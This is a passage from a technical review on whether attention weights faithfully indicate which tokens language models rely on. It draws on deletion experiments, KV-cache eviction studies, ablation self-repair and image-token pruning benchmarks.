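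Deleting the word with the most attention changed the predicted label in 8.4 percent of texts with one form of attention and 5.4 percent with another, averaged over all networks and five datasets. Deleting the word ranked highest by gradient changed the label in 8.2 and 6.9 percent, and deleting the word ranked highest by attention times gradient changed it in 11.7 and 8.2 percent. The combined score therefore kept its advantage when whole words were deleted, while the gradient alone beat attention in only one of the two forms. These averages combine BERT with other networks, and they concern the added attention layer, not BERT's own heads.

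*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports similar evidence from a recent language model. When a prompt forbade a particular word, attention was nearly identical whether or not the model used the word. The paper treats attention weights as a routing signal rather than a direct indicator of information use.

### A theorem about brackets

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved that transformers can solve the same artificial task with very different attention patterns. The task is to continue strings of nested brackets of several types, with a limit on nesting depth. For example, "[()]" is valid but "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a model needs the type of the last unclosed bracket, so a person would expect a good model to attend mainly to that bracket.

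The theorem concerns a two-layer, left-to-right transformer whose first layer passes on only the type and nesting depth of each bracket. Suppose this model predicts as well as possible for strings of every length, and every bracket's value vector still contributes something after normalisation, the step that rescales the attention output to a fixed length. Then the theorem requires only that the contributions of each matched pair of brackets to the second layer cancel. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition.

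The condition constrains attention only loosely. If a closing bracket gives 0.2 of its attention to an earlier "(" and 0.1 to its partner ")", the two contributions cancel when the value of ")" is −2 times the value of "(". The ratio between the two weights can take many values, but it must be the same for every closing bracket.

The proof that balance is necessary has three steps:

1. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket and insert the same matched pair into it many times. The correct prediction for the next bracket does not change.
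2. If the pair's contributions did not cancel, their sum would grow with every copy and eventually dominate the attention output. Normalisation would then shrink everything else toward zero.
3. The model would lose the type of the last unmatched open bracket, so it could not predict optimally at every length. The contributions must therefore cancel.

Conversely, Wen and colleagues show that balance is sufficient when the first layer's vectors are linearly independent at each depth and the feed-forward part after the second attention layer is large enough. A second theorem gives an approximate version for models nearly optimal on strings of limited length.

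Even a transformer that attends equally to all preceding brackets can solve the task if each string begins with a special starting token. In "([][]", such a model gives "(" and each inner bracket the same weight. Deleting one inner "[]" pair leaves the correct prediction unchanged, but replacing "(" with "[" changes which closing bracket is valid. Tokens with equal attention weights can therefore have very different effects on the output.

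The theorem shows what is possible, but training might still favour the pattern that a person expects. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained small two-layer models from 40 random starting points. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most did not attend mainly to the last unmatched open bracket. On one test string, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns.

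The difference fell to 0.24 with one version of the theorem's restricted first layer. In that version, different random starts led to similar attention, but changing the first layer's vectors or the learning rate still produced varied patterns. The larger variation therefore comes from models that don't exactly meet the theorem's assumptions.

A regular attention pattern can also be irrelevant to the task. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy its input, and some layers attended neatly to closing brackets or to one type of bracket. These patterns don't help with copying, which the model can do by passing each token along its own residual stream. Someone who saw only the attention maps might conclude that the model was matching brackets.

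### What both sides accept

Jain and Wallace and their critics disagree less than their titles suggest. Both sides accept that attention in LSTM classifiers correlates weakly with gradients and leave-one-out effects, and that different attention weights can sometimes support the same predictions. Jain and Wallace concede that a trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights, that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, and that gradients are not a ground truth. They suggest that sparse attention, which lets only a few words contribute, may be more transparent. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their own results are a reason for anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights to be cautious. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether an explanation must be faithful or only plausible.

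In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe the debate as a move from looking at attention to intervening on it. In their account, distinguishing plausible from faithful explanations resolved the conflict, and experiments that switch off whole heads then provided causal evidence, which attention maps lack. They conclude that attention is a partial but valuable signal when researchers test it by intervention.

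The conclusion fits the experiments, but the review misreports some of them. It attributes a correlation of 0.28 between gradient scores and the effects of removing BERT heads to Serrano and Smith, who did not test BERT or any other model with several heads. It also credits Wiegreffe and Pinter with showing that switching off heads can validate attention, but their models had a single attention layer and they switched off no heads. In any case, switching off a head shows whether the model needs that head, while the claim behind token pruning is about which tokens the model needs.

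## Deletion experiments on language models

The most direct test of SpAtten's claim compares how much attention each part of a text receives with the effect of deleting it. Kolawole and Smith (2026) ran such a test in *EPIKV* on reasoning models, which write out a long solution before answering.

### Overwriting parts of a solution

Kolawole and Smith took mathematics problems that a Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters had solved correctly, and labelled each part of the solution in three steps:

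1. They overwrote 32 consecutive tokens, which kept the text the same length.
2. They had the model write the answer again from the altered text.
3. If the answer changed, they marked the 32 tokens as important.

They then moved the window forward by 16 tokens and repeated the test. Most tokens fell into two windows, and a token counted as important if testing either window changed the answer.

One problem asks how many divisors 196 has. Overwriting changed the model's answer for only 3 of the 62 windows. One covered the sentence in which the model chose a method, and the other two covered the conclusion. Overwriting any part of the factorisation of 196 did not change the answer, presumably because the model could redo the factorisation or read the result later in the text.

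Kolawole and Smith compared these labels with each token's cumulative attention, the score H2O uses. They also tested a signal that doesn't use attention weights: how much the residual stream at layer 10 changes from one token to the next. The table shows the rank correlations on two sets of competition problems.

| | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative attention | +0.050 | −0.011 |
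| Change in the residual stream | +0.141 | +0.120 |
| Standard error of each correlation | 0.113 | 0.354 |
| Independent solutions | 78 | 8 |

Cumulative attention had almost no measurable relation to importance. However, given the standard error on MATH-500, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.27, and eight solutions are too few to conclude much about AIME. The gap between the two signals is smaller than one standard error on both datasets. A paired test on the same solutions might distinguish them more clearly, but Kolawole and Smith do not report one.

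The comparison also favoured the residual-stream signal, because Kolawole and Smith had chosen its layer using MATH-500 labels and averaged it over 64 tokens. Without the averaging, its correlation on MATH-500 was 0.041, slightly below that of cumulative attention. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the averaged signal had a correlation of −0.048. The study is therefore stronger evidence that cumulative attention is a weak guide than that the residual-stream signal is a good one.

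### Replacing sentences and blocking attention

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoided overwriting text by letting the model write a different sentence. They had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model continue a solution 100 times with a given sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They compared the final answers, leaving out continuations in which the new sentence meant the same as the original.

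Bogdan and colleagues also looked for heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have larger effects on the rest of the solution, with an average rank correlation of 0.22 (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.30). This result is more clearly positive than the one for cumulative attention, but it comes from selected heads and only 20 solutions to ten problems. They also warn that a sentence's position in the solution confounds the attention measure.

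A third experiment blocked all attention to one sentence, in every head and layer, and measured the effect on each later sentence. These effects had a correlation of only 0.20 with the effects of replacing sentences, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The two causal measures therefore agreed about as weakly as attention agreed with one of them. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention isolates the direct effect of one sentence on another, while replacement also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between and random variation between continuations. A low correlation between attention and a single causal measure is thus weaker evidence against attention as an explanation than it first appears.

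In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared deleting a reasoning step with a method that needs less computation, setting the attention to the step to zero in just one layer. They ranked the steps by each method, deleted up to the top 20 percent, and measured how much less probable the later text became. On GSM8K with a Llama-based model, rankings from deletion scored 231 and those from the attention method scored 107. Deletion also scored roughly two to three times as high on the other three models. The final measurement favoured deletion because it also deleted steps. Still, removing attention in one layer did not reproduce the effect of removing the text.

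### Why a weak score can still work for eviction

Kolawole and Smith also used cumulative attention to choose which tokens to evict from the cache, and it did much better at this. With a cache of 1,024 tokens, the Llama-based model solved 66.7 percent of 495 MATH-500 problems, compared with 69.9 percent without eviction. This small loss needs explaining, because cumulative attention hardly predicts a token's importance.

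Eviction can work even with a poor ranking, partly because most of a solution is dispensable. Overwriting a window changed the answer in fewer than one case in five, so many tokens are safe to evict. The median solution had 2,273 tokens without eviction, so the cache could hold almost half of it. The eviction rule also always kept the first four tokens and the latest 128. An evicted token has already passed some of its content to later positions, whereas overwriting a window forces the model to read altered text.

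Results were worse with a smaller cache or a different model. With a cache of 512 tokens, accuracy fell to 56.6 percent. With a cache of 1,024 tokens, the accuracy of a Qwen-based model with 7 billion parameters fell from 79.0 to 65.3 percent.

Across the methods and models that Kolawole and Smith tested, most of the errors that eviction added came from generations that never stopped. In one case, a model had to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. It reached the correct answer, 2220, repeated "which is 2220" 279 times, and then wrote the digit 2 until it hit the limit of 8,192 tokens. The table shows how many of the 495 problems had each kind of error with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

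| Tokens kept | Llama: never stopped | Llama: wrong answer | Qwen: never stopped | Qwen: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89 | 60 | 55 | 49 |
| Highest cumulative attention (H2O) | 97 | 68 | 124 | 48 |
| Most recently attended (RaaS) | 87 | 62 | 99 | 50 |
| EpiKV, Kolawole and Smith's method | 91 | 56 | 73 | 50 |

Generations that never stopped made up half of the 16 errors that H2O added on the Llama-based model and all of those it added on the Qwen-based model. Measuring a token's importance by how its deletion changes the answer may therefore miss whether the token helps the model stop when it has finished.

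Keeping more tokens did not solve the problem alone. In a test on 100 problems, Kolawole and Smith filled unused cache slots using a score fixed when each token was generated, and endless generations rose from 23 to 38. It helped to fill the cache with the tokens that the last eight positions attended to. Attention can therefore be a useful signal when it comes from the positions the model is currently computing, as Bilal and colleagues also found.

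Two methods can solve the same number of problems but differ widely in which ones they solve. On the Llama-based model, RaaS and the full cache had equal totals, but each solved 42 problems that the other missed. The accuracy of an eviction rule depends not only on which tokens it keeps but also on how their positions are numbered. When Kolawole and Smith renumbered the positions to close the gaps left by evicted tokens, H2O solved 5 of 100 problems, compared with 72 under the original numbering. The two runs used different computing platforms, but this is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

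In a smaller comparison, *Not All Thoughts Need HBM* (2026) evicted 5 percent of tokens on GSM8K using several scores, including attention multiplied by the size of the value vector. Cumulative attention alone did best, with 58 percent of answers correct. The test used only 50 problems and the confidence interval ran from 43 to 72 percent, so the ranking of the scores is uncertain.

### Raising attention to function words

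If a token's influence comes from the attention it receives, raising that attention should change the model's behaviour. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this on articles, prepositions and punctuation. They added a constant of up to 2 to the score of every such token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. At a distance of five tokens, this raised the average attention to function words by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

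| Model | Random seeds | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | no significant improvement at any distance |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | no significant improvement at any distance |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | harm of up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | average gain of 1.6 points at 10 to 30 tokens, loss of 0.3 at 40 to 90 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing more than it drives it. They report a net effect of about zero on OPT-1.3B and call the LLaMA-3.2-3B result preliminary because it uses only two seeds. The experiment covers only small models and one class of token. They checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although their argument depends most on the absence of effects at 40 to 90 tokens.

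The strength of the intervention is unclear. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4, so if function words held 0.2 of a head's attention, their share should have risen to 0.65, an increase of far more than 24 percent. The outcome measure is also unclear. Dangal and Shakya report a change in "degradation", but their only formula for degradation measures how attention falls with distance, not how well the model predicts text. The null results may therefore be weaker evidence about behaviour than the conclusion suggests.

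A null result would not settle whether attention predicts deletion effects, because a model may need a word and already be taking everything useful from it. Function words did matter to OPT-1.3B in another of their experiments. Replacing the prepositions in the 60 tokens before a target word with line breaks lowered the word's probability by 0.095 on average, while replacing the same number of random content words lowered it by 0.068.

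Dangal and Shakya cite a retrieval test as further evidence that attention does not predict performance, but in its main comparison, the model whose attention fell less performed better. At a distance of 80 tokens, attention had fallen from its level at five tokens by 82 percent in OPT-1.3B and by 90 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84 percent of trials, against 58.5 percent for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Within each model, however, retrieval improved with distance while attention fell. This is evidence against a simple link between attention and performance, although changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

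### Attention over layers

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, found a larger gap between weight and effect in a model that also applies a softmax to its earlier layers. In this design, called Block Attention Residuals, each attention or feed-forward part receives a weighted average of earlier results instead of their plain sum. These results are the tokens' starting vectors, summaries of completed blocks of layers, and the block in progress.

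The model had 0.6 billion parameters and had to pick the value that a prompt had paired with a given name. To measure a source's effect, Javadov set its attention weights to zero, rescaled the others, and recorded the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer.

| Source | Weight, attention parts | Drop | Weight, feed-forward parts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
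| Latest completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Block in progress | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the feed-forward parts, the block in progress had the largest weight, but removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by only 1.25 nats, which divides the probability by about 3.5. The starting vectors had less than half that weight, and removing them divided the probability by about 590. The latest completed block received almost a tenth of the weight, but removing it had no detectable effect in either part.

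Averaging explains some of this gap. Almost all of the effect of the starting vectors came from the first third of the layers, but the reported weights are averages over all layers. Javadov also measured the weights only at the final token, but did not limit the removals to that position. An average weight can hide the few places where a source matters, and cumulative attention can have the same problem. These weights apply to layers rather than tokens, and the results come from one small model on an artificial task that it solved only 54 percent of the time. The results show that a softmax weight can be a poor guide to causal effect even when training has shaped it, but they do not show how often this happens with tokens.

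### When the same information appears twice

All these comparisons judge attention by how well it matches the effect of a removal. As with "dull" and "tedious" earlier, that standard fails when a text repeats itself. One of Kolawole and Smith's solutions works out the perimeter of a hexagon as 42 inches at least five times. Each statement could receive plenty of attention, yet deleting any one of them might change nothing. Repetition could therefore partly explain a weak correlation between attention and the effects of single deletions.

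*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured how often this happens in long documents that models read as page images. Gray boxes covered either one copy of a fact or every copy. For 41 to 56 percent of the items tested, covering one copy made the fact seem unnecessary, but covering every copy changed the answer.

The second source can also be the model's memory. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and the model answers a question about the capital of France. Deleting the sentence will probably have little effect, whether the model took the answer from it or from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion can distinguish the two cases, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Deleting one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. ContextCite, a method that fits a simple additive model to the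 results of many random deletions, scored 0.507 on one of those models.

Additive models cannot capture duplicates, because the effect of deleting one copy depends on whether the other is present. When Wei and colleagues added deletions of two steps at a time to their additive model, its score on the Llama-based model rose only from 231.0 to 232.4.

Duplicates can reduce the measured importance of a piece of information, but according to *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), they can also inflate its total credit, because each copy gives the method another chance to record an effect. Deletion can also assign overwhelming credit to the question, because without it the model has nothing to answer, however informative the rest of the context is.

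### When deletion creates unnatural text

A deletion can also change the output because the altered text is strange. Kolawole and Smith first overwrote windows of text with the end-of-text token, which also signaled the model to stop. They repeated the test with three fillers that don't carry this signal.

| Filler | Windows that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| End-of-text token | 17.6% |
| Unused padding token | 11.5% |
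| One random token, repeated | 11.4% |
| Different random tokens | 11.8% |

About a third of the original changes therefore came from the stop signal rather than the lost content. The reported correlations with cumulative attention use the end-of-text filler. With different random tokens as filler, the average correlation for the residual-stream signal in layers 7 to 13 fell from 0.077 to 0.019, so the choice of filler can matter as much as the choice of signal.

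*ICE* (2026) found that faithfulness scores for explanations differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how tokens were removed. In 18 of 56 English set-ups that used deletion, the explanations did worse than random ones. A single faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how tokens were removed and how random rankings performed on the same test.

When deleting a token changes a model's output, the token did not necessarily carry relevant information. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), removing a single token that seems incidental to a person could reduce a model's accuracy on a question from 100 percent to zero, and the effect differed greatly between nearly identical questions. The output depended on those tokens, probably because the model had learned a superficial pattern. Knowing this helps explain the output, but calling the tokens "important"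 would mislead a reader who takes that to mean "relevant to the problem."

### When other parts of the model compensate

Deletion can also underestimate a component's importance because of self-repair. When researchers switch off one component of a model, later components often change in ways that preserve part of the original output. Early examples include backup heads in GPT-2, which seem to take over when the heads that normally supply an answer are switched off.

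Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already working against the original one before anyone removed it. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score of the right answer, a later component subtracts 2 in response to that neuron, and everything else adds 4. The total is 7. Without the neuron's signal, the later component has nothing to oppose, so its −2 becomes 0 and the total is 4. The neuron contributed 5 directly, but its removal costs only 3. No component has switched on to repair the damage. (The numbers are invented.)

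To test this, they asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then weakened the signal in these neurons gradually instead of removing it at once. Let λ be 1 for the intact signal, 0 for the midpoint between a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 for the signal of the opposite statement. A later component's contribution E to the verdict followed a straight line:

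E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the neurons' signal, and γ is the coupling strength. If γ is negative, the component opposes the neurons' signal, as in the example, where "own" is 0 and γ is −2. A component that reacted only to serious damage would instead stay constant at first and then change.

Of the 81 later components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted contributions at intermediate values fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model. Seven of the ten heads tested in GPT-2 fitted the same pattern, all opposing the signal. An earlier study by Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

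The new account also explains why different ways of switching off a neuron give different results. If v is the value that replaces the neuron's activation, m is the midpoint between its activations on the true and false statements, and Δ is the false-statement activation minus the true one, then:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart, so m is 4 and Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to zero then gives λ = −2. This pushes the neuron past its normal value for "false" rather than just removing the signal for "true", much as an end-of-text filler adds its own signal to a sentence.

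Ahmad and colleagues studied one task with a one-word answer and selected components whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of opposing to reinforcing components may not hold elsewhere. They changed neurons inside the model, not words in its input, so it remains untested whether the same linear rule holds when a word is deleted. If it does, deletion correctly measures how much the final output depends on a word, but can understate how much the word contributes before other components oppose it. When a word has a large attention weight but a small deletion effect, the cause could then be this opposition rather than the word having little influence on the model.

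## Benchmarks as evidence: what it shows that a pruned model still answers correctly

Most papers on pruning do not measure deletion effects. They report that the pruned model still answers benchmark questions correctly, and it is tempting to treat this as proof that the score found the right tokens. The argument runs as follows:

1. Once a rule has removed a token, the model can no longer read it.
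2. The model still gives the correct answer.
3. The remaining tokens were therefore enough for that answer.
4. The remaining tokens are therefore the ones the model relies on.

Step 3 follows, but a token may have passed information to other positions before it was pruned. The remaining tokens were therefore enough together with any information they had already received from the pruned ones.

Step 4 does not follow. Suppose a rule reduces "a dull, tedious film" to "dull" and "film", and the classifier still labels the review negative. The unpruned model may have used "tedious" as well, and the pruned model may not have needed "film". A rule that kept "tedious" instead of "dull" would probably have produced the same label.

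### SpAtten's accuracy results

Wang and colleagues report that SpAtten reduced the number of tokens 1.9-fold on average across 30 benchmarks, leaving a little over half of them, without losing accuracy. On one GPT-2 benchmark the reduction was about fourfold.

For each task, Wang and colleagues tried several combinations of settings, looking for one that did not lose accuracy, though they accepted a 2 percent loss for BERT-Large on SQuAD. The accuracy they reported is therefore partly a result of how they chose the settings. They also fine-tuned the models after pruning, so the results show how many tokens a retrained model can do without.

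The exact choice of tokens seems to have mattered little. For a given overall pruning ratio, the way Wang and colleagues divided the pruning among the layers made no significant difference, although different divisions leave different tokens in the middle layers. Choosing the same number of tokens at random would have tested this directly, but the paper instead compares SpAtten with other processors and accelerators.

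### When pruning improves the answers

Pruning sometimes raises accuracy, which would not happen if the unpruned model ignored the removed tokens. Wang and colleagues saw this at small pruning ratios, where fine-tuning could be the reason, but it also happens without training. When Kim and Park (2026) evicted half of the cache in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, the LongBench average rose from 45.35 to 47.47 for a Llama model and from 47.27 to 48.92 for a Qwen model. Kolawole and Smith measured 71.9 percent accuracy on MATH-500 using cumulative attention with a cache of 2,048 tokens, compared with 69.9 percent without eviction, even though cumulative attention correlates weakly with deletion effects. *Stop Looking for Important Tokens in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports that a pruned model also beat the unpruned one on POPE, which tests whether models claim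 to see objects that are not in an image.

These gains are small, and chance may account for some of them. Where they are real, the removed tokens had been affecting the answers, usually for the worse. That is a good reason to prune them, but a list of the surviving tokens omits part of what influenced the unpruned model's answers. Equal accuracy can also hide such changes. For example, RaaS and the full cache solved the same number of problems, but not the same ones.

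### Random and reversed selection of image tokens

The clearest comparisons with random selection come from models that read images. In *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) pruned some of the 576 image tokens in a LLaVA model with 7 billion parameters. Their version of FastV keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention from the last position of the prompt. They also tested the reverse, keeping the tokens that receive the least. The table shows how much of the unpruned model's performance remained, averaged over eight benchmarks.

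| What the model keeps | 144 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of neighbouring tokens | 96.4% | 87.6% |
| Random tokens | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Most attended tokens in each part of the image | 93.2% | 87.2% |
| Most attended tokens overall (FastV) | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Least attended tokens overall | 70.8% | 61.8% |

Random selection beat FastV by 5 points with 144 tokens and by 11 with 64. Wen, Gao and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the position of the tokens FastV keeps. On 8,910 examples, it was much more likely to keep tokens near the end of the sequence, which come from the bottom of the image. When FastV had to choose a fixed number of tokens from each part of the image, it recovered most of the loss but still scored slightly below random selection.

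Attention scores did carry some information, because keeping the least attended tokens gave far worse results than keeping random ones. Part of that difference may come from position, since reversing the ranking probably concentrates the kept tokens at the opposite end of the image.

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs, the model scored 50.0 without pruning and 48.4 with only the 64 least attended tokens. Almost any selection preserves accuracy on such a benchmark, so a good result there is very little evidence about the attention score. On MMBench, keeping the least attended tokens cut the result from 64.7 to 24.0. On TextVQA, where the model has to read writing in the image, FastV scored 53.6 with 144 tokens, compared with 51.7 for random selection.

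*Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) offers an explanation for this pattern, which is that many questions in general benchmarks need only coarse information. Simply shrinking the image beat elaborate token compression methods on those benchmarks, but did worse than them on tasks that need fine detail, such as reading charts.

Two pruning rules can also reach similar accuracy with different tokens. Song, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, compared a rule based on attention in the image encoder with one that selects varied tokens relevant to the question. They measured overlap as the number of tokens that both rules kept, divided by the number that at least one kept. Over four benchmarks and two token budgets, the overlap ranged from 0.18 to 0.39. The lowest value was on GQA, and at that level two sets of 64 tokens share only about 20. The rules still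 scored 55.6 and 58.7 percent on GQA, and their scores were mostly closer on the other benchmarks.

The choice of tokens affects individual answers, even where the total scores are similar. When Song and colleagues compared variants of the two selection rules on GQA, the model answered 13.4 percent of questions correctly under one and incorrectly under the other. Two runs of the attention variant that differed only in a set of slightly altered images disagreed on 2.4 percent. Song and colleagues also found that attention rankings changed markedly when they altered an image in ways that kept its meaning, for example by changing the colour of the padding around it.

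In *RI-Prune*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the tokens kept by different pruning rules affect a model's answers to questions about several images at once. They blanked one image token at a time and recorded the fall in the model's score for the correct answer. In a second test, they blanked every image token, restored one, and recorded the rise. They then added up these effects over the tokens each rule kept. With 4.6 percent of the tokens kept, two attention-based rules did only marginally better than random selection.

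The sums treat each token's effect as independent, so they can miss evidence that appears in several places. They also concern the correct answer, which is not always the one the model gives. Still, the finding shows that a usable pruning rule need not select tokens with large individual effects.

### Random eviction from the cache

Random selection does well on text too, if it keeps the question. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Random Attention*, tested this on reasoning models, whose caches fill up with their own long solutions. Their rule never evicts the prompt and keeps a random selection of the other tokens for each head. They call it a null hypothesis, meaning that a score that cannot beat it under equal conditions is not extracting usable information.

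They compared random eviction with four scored rules in 60 comparisons, covering three models and five sets of results, mostly with about a quarter of the cache. Random eviction was significantly better in 31 comparisons and significantly worse in one. The table shows the MATH-500 results for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, which solved 93.9 percent of the problems with a full cache.

| Tokens kept | Prompt can be evicted | Prompt always kept |
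|---|---|---|
| SnapKV: most attention from recent positions | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| R-KV: the same, with a penalty for similar tokens | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| Most recent tokens | 24.6% | 84.3% |
| Random tokens | 45.9% | 87.4% |

Both scores appear far better than random selection when the prompt can be pruned, but they are slightly worse when it is protected. The scores had helped mostly by keeping the question, and R-KV gained almost nothing from protection because it had already kept most of the question. The comparison did not include H2O, so it does not directly test a cumulative score.

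Wang, Qiu and colleagues attribute the success of random eviction to two kinds of repetition. A reasoning model keeps restating the results it still needs, and every head stores its own copy of each token. If eight heads each keep a random quarter of the tokens, about 90 percent of tokens survive in at least one head. To test whether a model can use such scattered copies, they planted a fact in a solution and controlled which heads kept it. The model retrieved the fact in 3 percent of trials when only the best single head kept it, 60 percent when two heads did, and 99 percent when all eight did. But on real MATH-500 solutions, choosing the same random tokens for every head lowered the score by at most 0.3 points, so the repetition in the text was usually enough.

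A score does help when a fact appears only once. In a final test, the model had to recall a passcode after 57 rounds of eviction. Random eviction never preserved the passcode, while R-KV preserved it in 83.6 percent of trials, probably because its penalty for similar tokens favours unusual ones. SnapKV preserved it in 0.4 percent of trials and TriAttention in 1.6 percent, even though TriAttention, which predicts future attention, was the strongest scored rule on the benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of which rule could keep a token the answer depended on.

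### Tokens that later queries need

A pruning rule has to choose which tokens to drop before the model has finished using them. *SpAtten* assumed that the same tokens would be unimportant for every generated word. *SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found partial support for this. The last 128 tokens of a prompt attended to much the same earlier tokens as the response did, and this agreement lasted throughout the response.

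The agreement held for one instruction at a time. When Li and colleagues paired the same document with different instructions, the model attended to different parts of it. If a user first asks when a contract ends and then asks who signed it, a cache compressed for the first question may have lost the signatures. Dropping tokens for the first question would not mean that the model had no use for them.

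Kim and Park looked for tokens that the current position ignores but later positions will need. Their method follows attention through intermediate tokens, using a version of PageRank, the algorithm that ranks a web page by the links it receives. If r is the list of token scores, u the starting list and Q the matrix of attention between tokens, each step computes:

new r = α r Q + (1 − α) u

In this invented example, α is 0.5 and u is the attention from the current position. Token A gives all its attention to itself. B gives 0.2 to A and 0.8 to itself. C gives 0.7 to A, 0.1 to B and 0.2 to itself.

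| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from the current position (u) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After passing it along the links (r Q) | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| New score | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

With room for two tokens, ranking by direct attention would evict A, and ranking by the new score would evict B. A ranks higher under the new score because C, the token in use now, depends heavily on it.

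In a test on essays with a Llama model, this score predicted later attention better than direct attention did, and evicting tokens by it changed the model's output distribution less. Kim and Park report these comparisons for a single layer, but the results point to a weakness of direct attention as a measure of what the model will need.

*BeaconKV* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) examined one attention head while a reasoning model solved a competition problem. Around token 1,080, most positions attended to roughly the latest 200 tokens, but tokens 1,068 and 1,090 attended to tokens 100 to 450, where the model had set out its plan. A rule based only on attention from the neighbouring positions would have marked the plan as safe to remove. Scoring tokens with 16 recent queries and 16 varied earlier ones gave better accuracy than the other sets of queries tested, at every cache size.

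### What randomness adds to eviction

A rule that always keeps the top-ranked tokens makes such mistakes permanent, because a token that falls below the cut-off once never returns. In *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make eviction partly random. In their version of SnapKV, tokens that receive more attention are more likely to stay, but no token is certain to be evicted. A token with a 90 percent chance of surviving each round has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten rounds.

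This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64.3 to 70.9 percent for a Qwen model with a cache of 512 tokens. A second method, CurDKV, scores tokens by the size of their keys and values after a random projection, which compresses each vector into a few random combinations of its entries. Drawing a new projection for every round, instead of reusing one, raised its accuracy from 78.6 to 87.6 percent, close to the 88.4 percent reached with the full cache. Chang and colleagues attribute the gains to a more varied set of tokens.

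Following the attention ranking less strictly therefore gave better results, which would be surprising if the ranking identified the tokens the model needed. The ranking did have some value, since fully random eviction scored only about 53 percent. But in this test random eviction could discard the question, which probably explains much of its low score.

### The same accuracy with different explanations

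Pruning can preserve accuracy and still change how a model's answers depend on the words in the input. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five language models on eight datasets. The study removed up to 16 whole attention layers and no tokens, so its results do not test attention scores, but they do test whether stable accuracy means that a model still works in the same way.

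At each stage they ranked the input tokens with LIME and a related method, Kernel SHAP, and then ran the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests. The table shows the LIME results for Llama-3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
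| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |

Removing one layer hardly affected accuracy, but the words that LIME ranked highest became much less necessary and much less sufficient for the answer. Removing three more layers largely reversed the change. This case is extreme, and such a large swing suggests that the measurements are unstable. Across the study, faithfulness often declined but sometimes improved, and it did not reliably follow accuracy. The tests of necessity and sufficiency also depend on the model's confidence, so a less confident model can score lower even if it uses the same words.

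Agreement between the explanations and human annotations stayed fairly stable, so a person judging by plausibility would have missed most of these changes.

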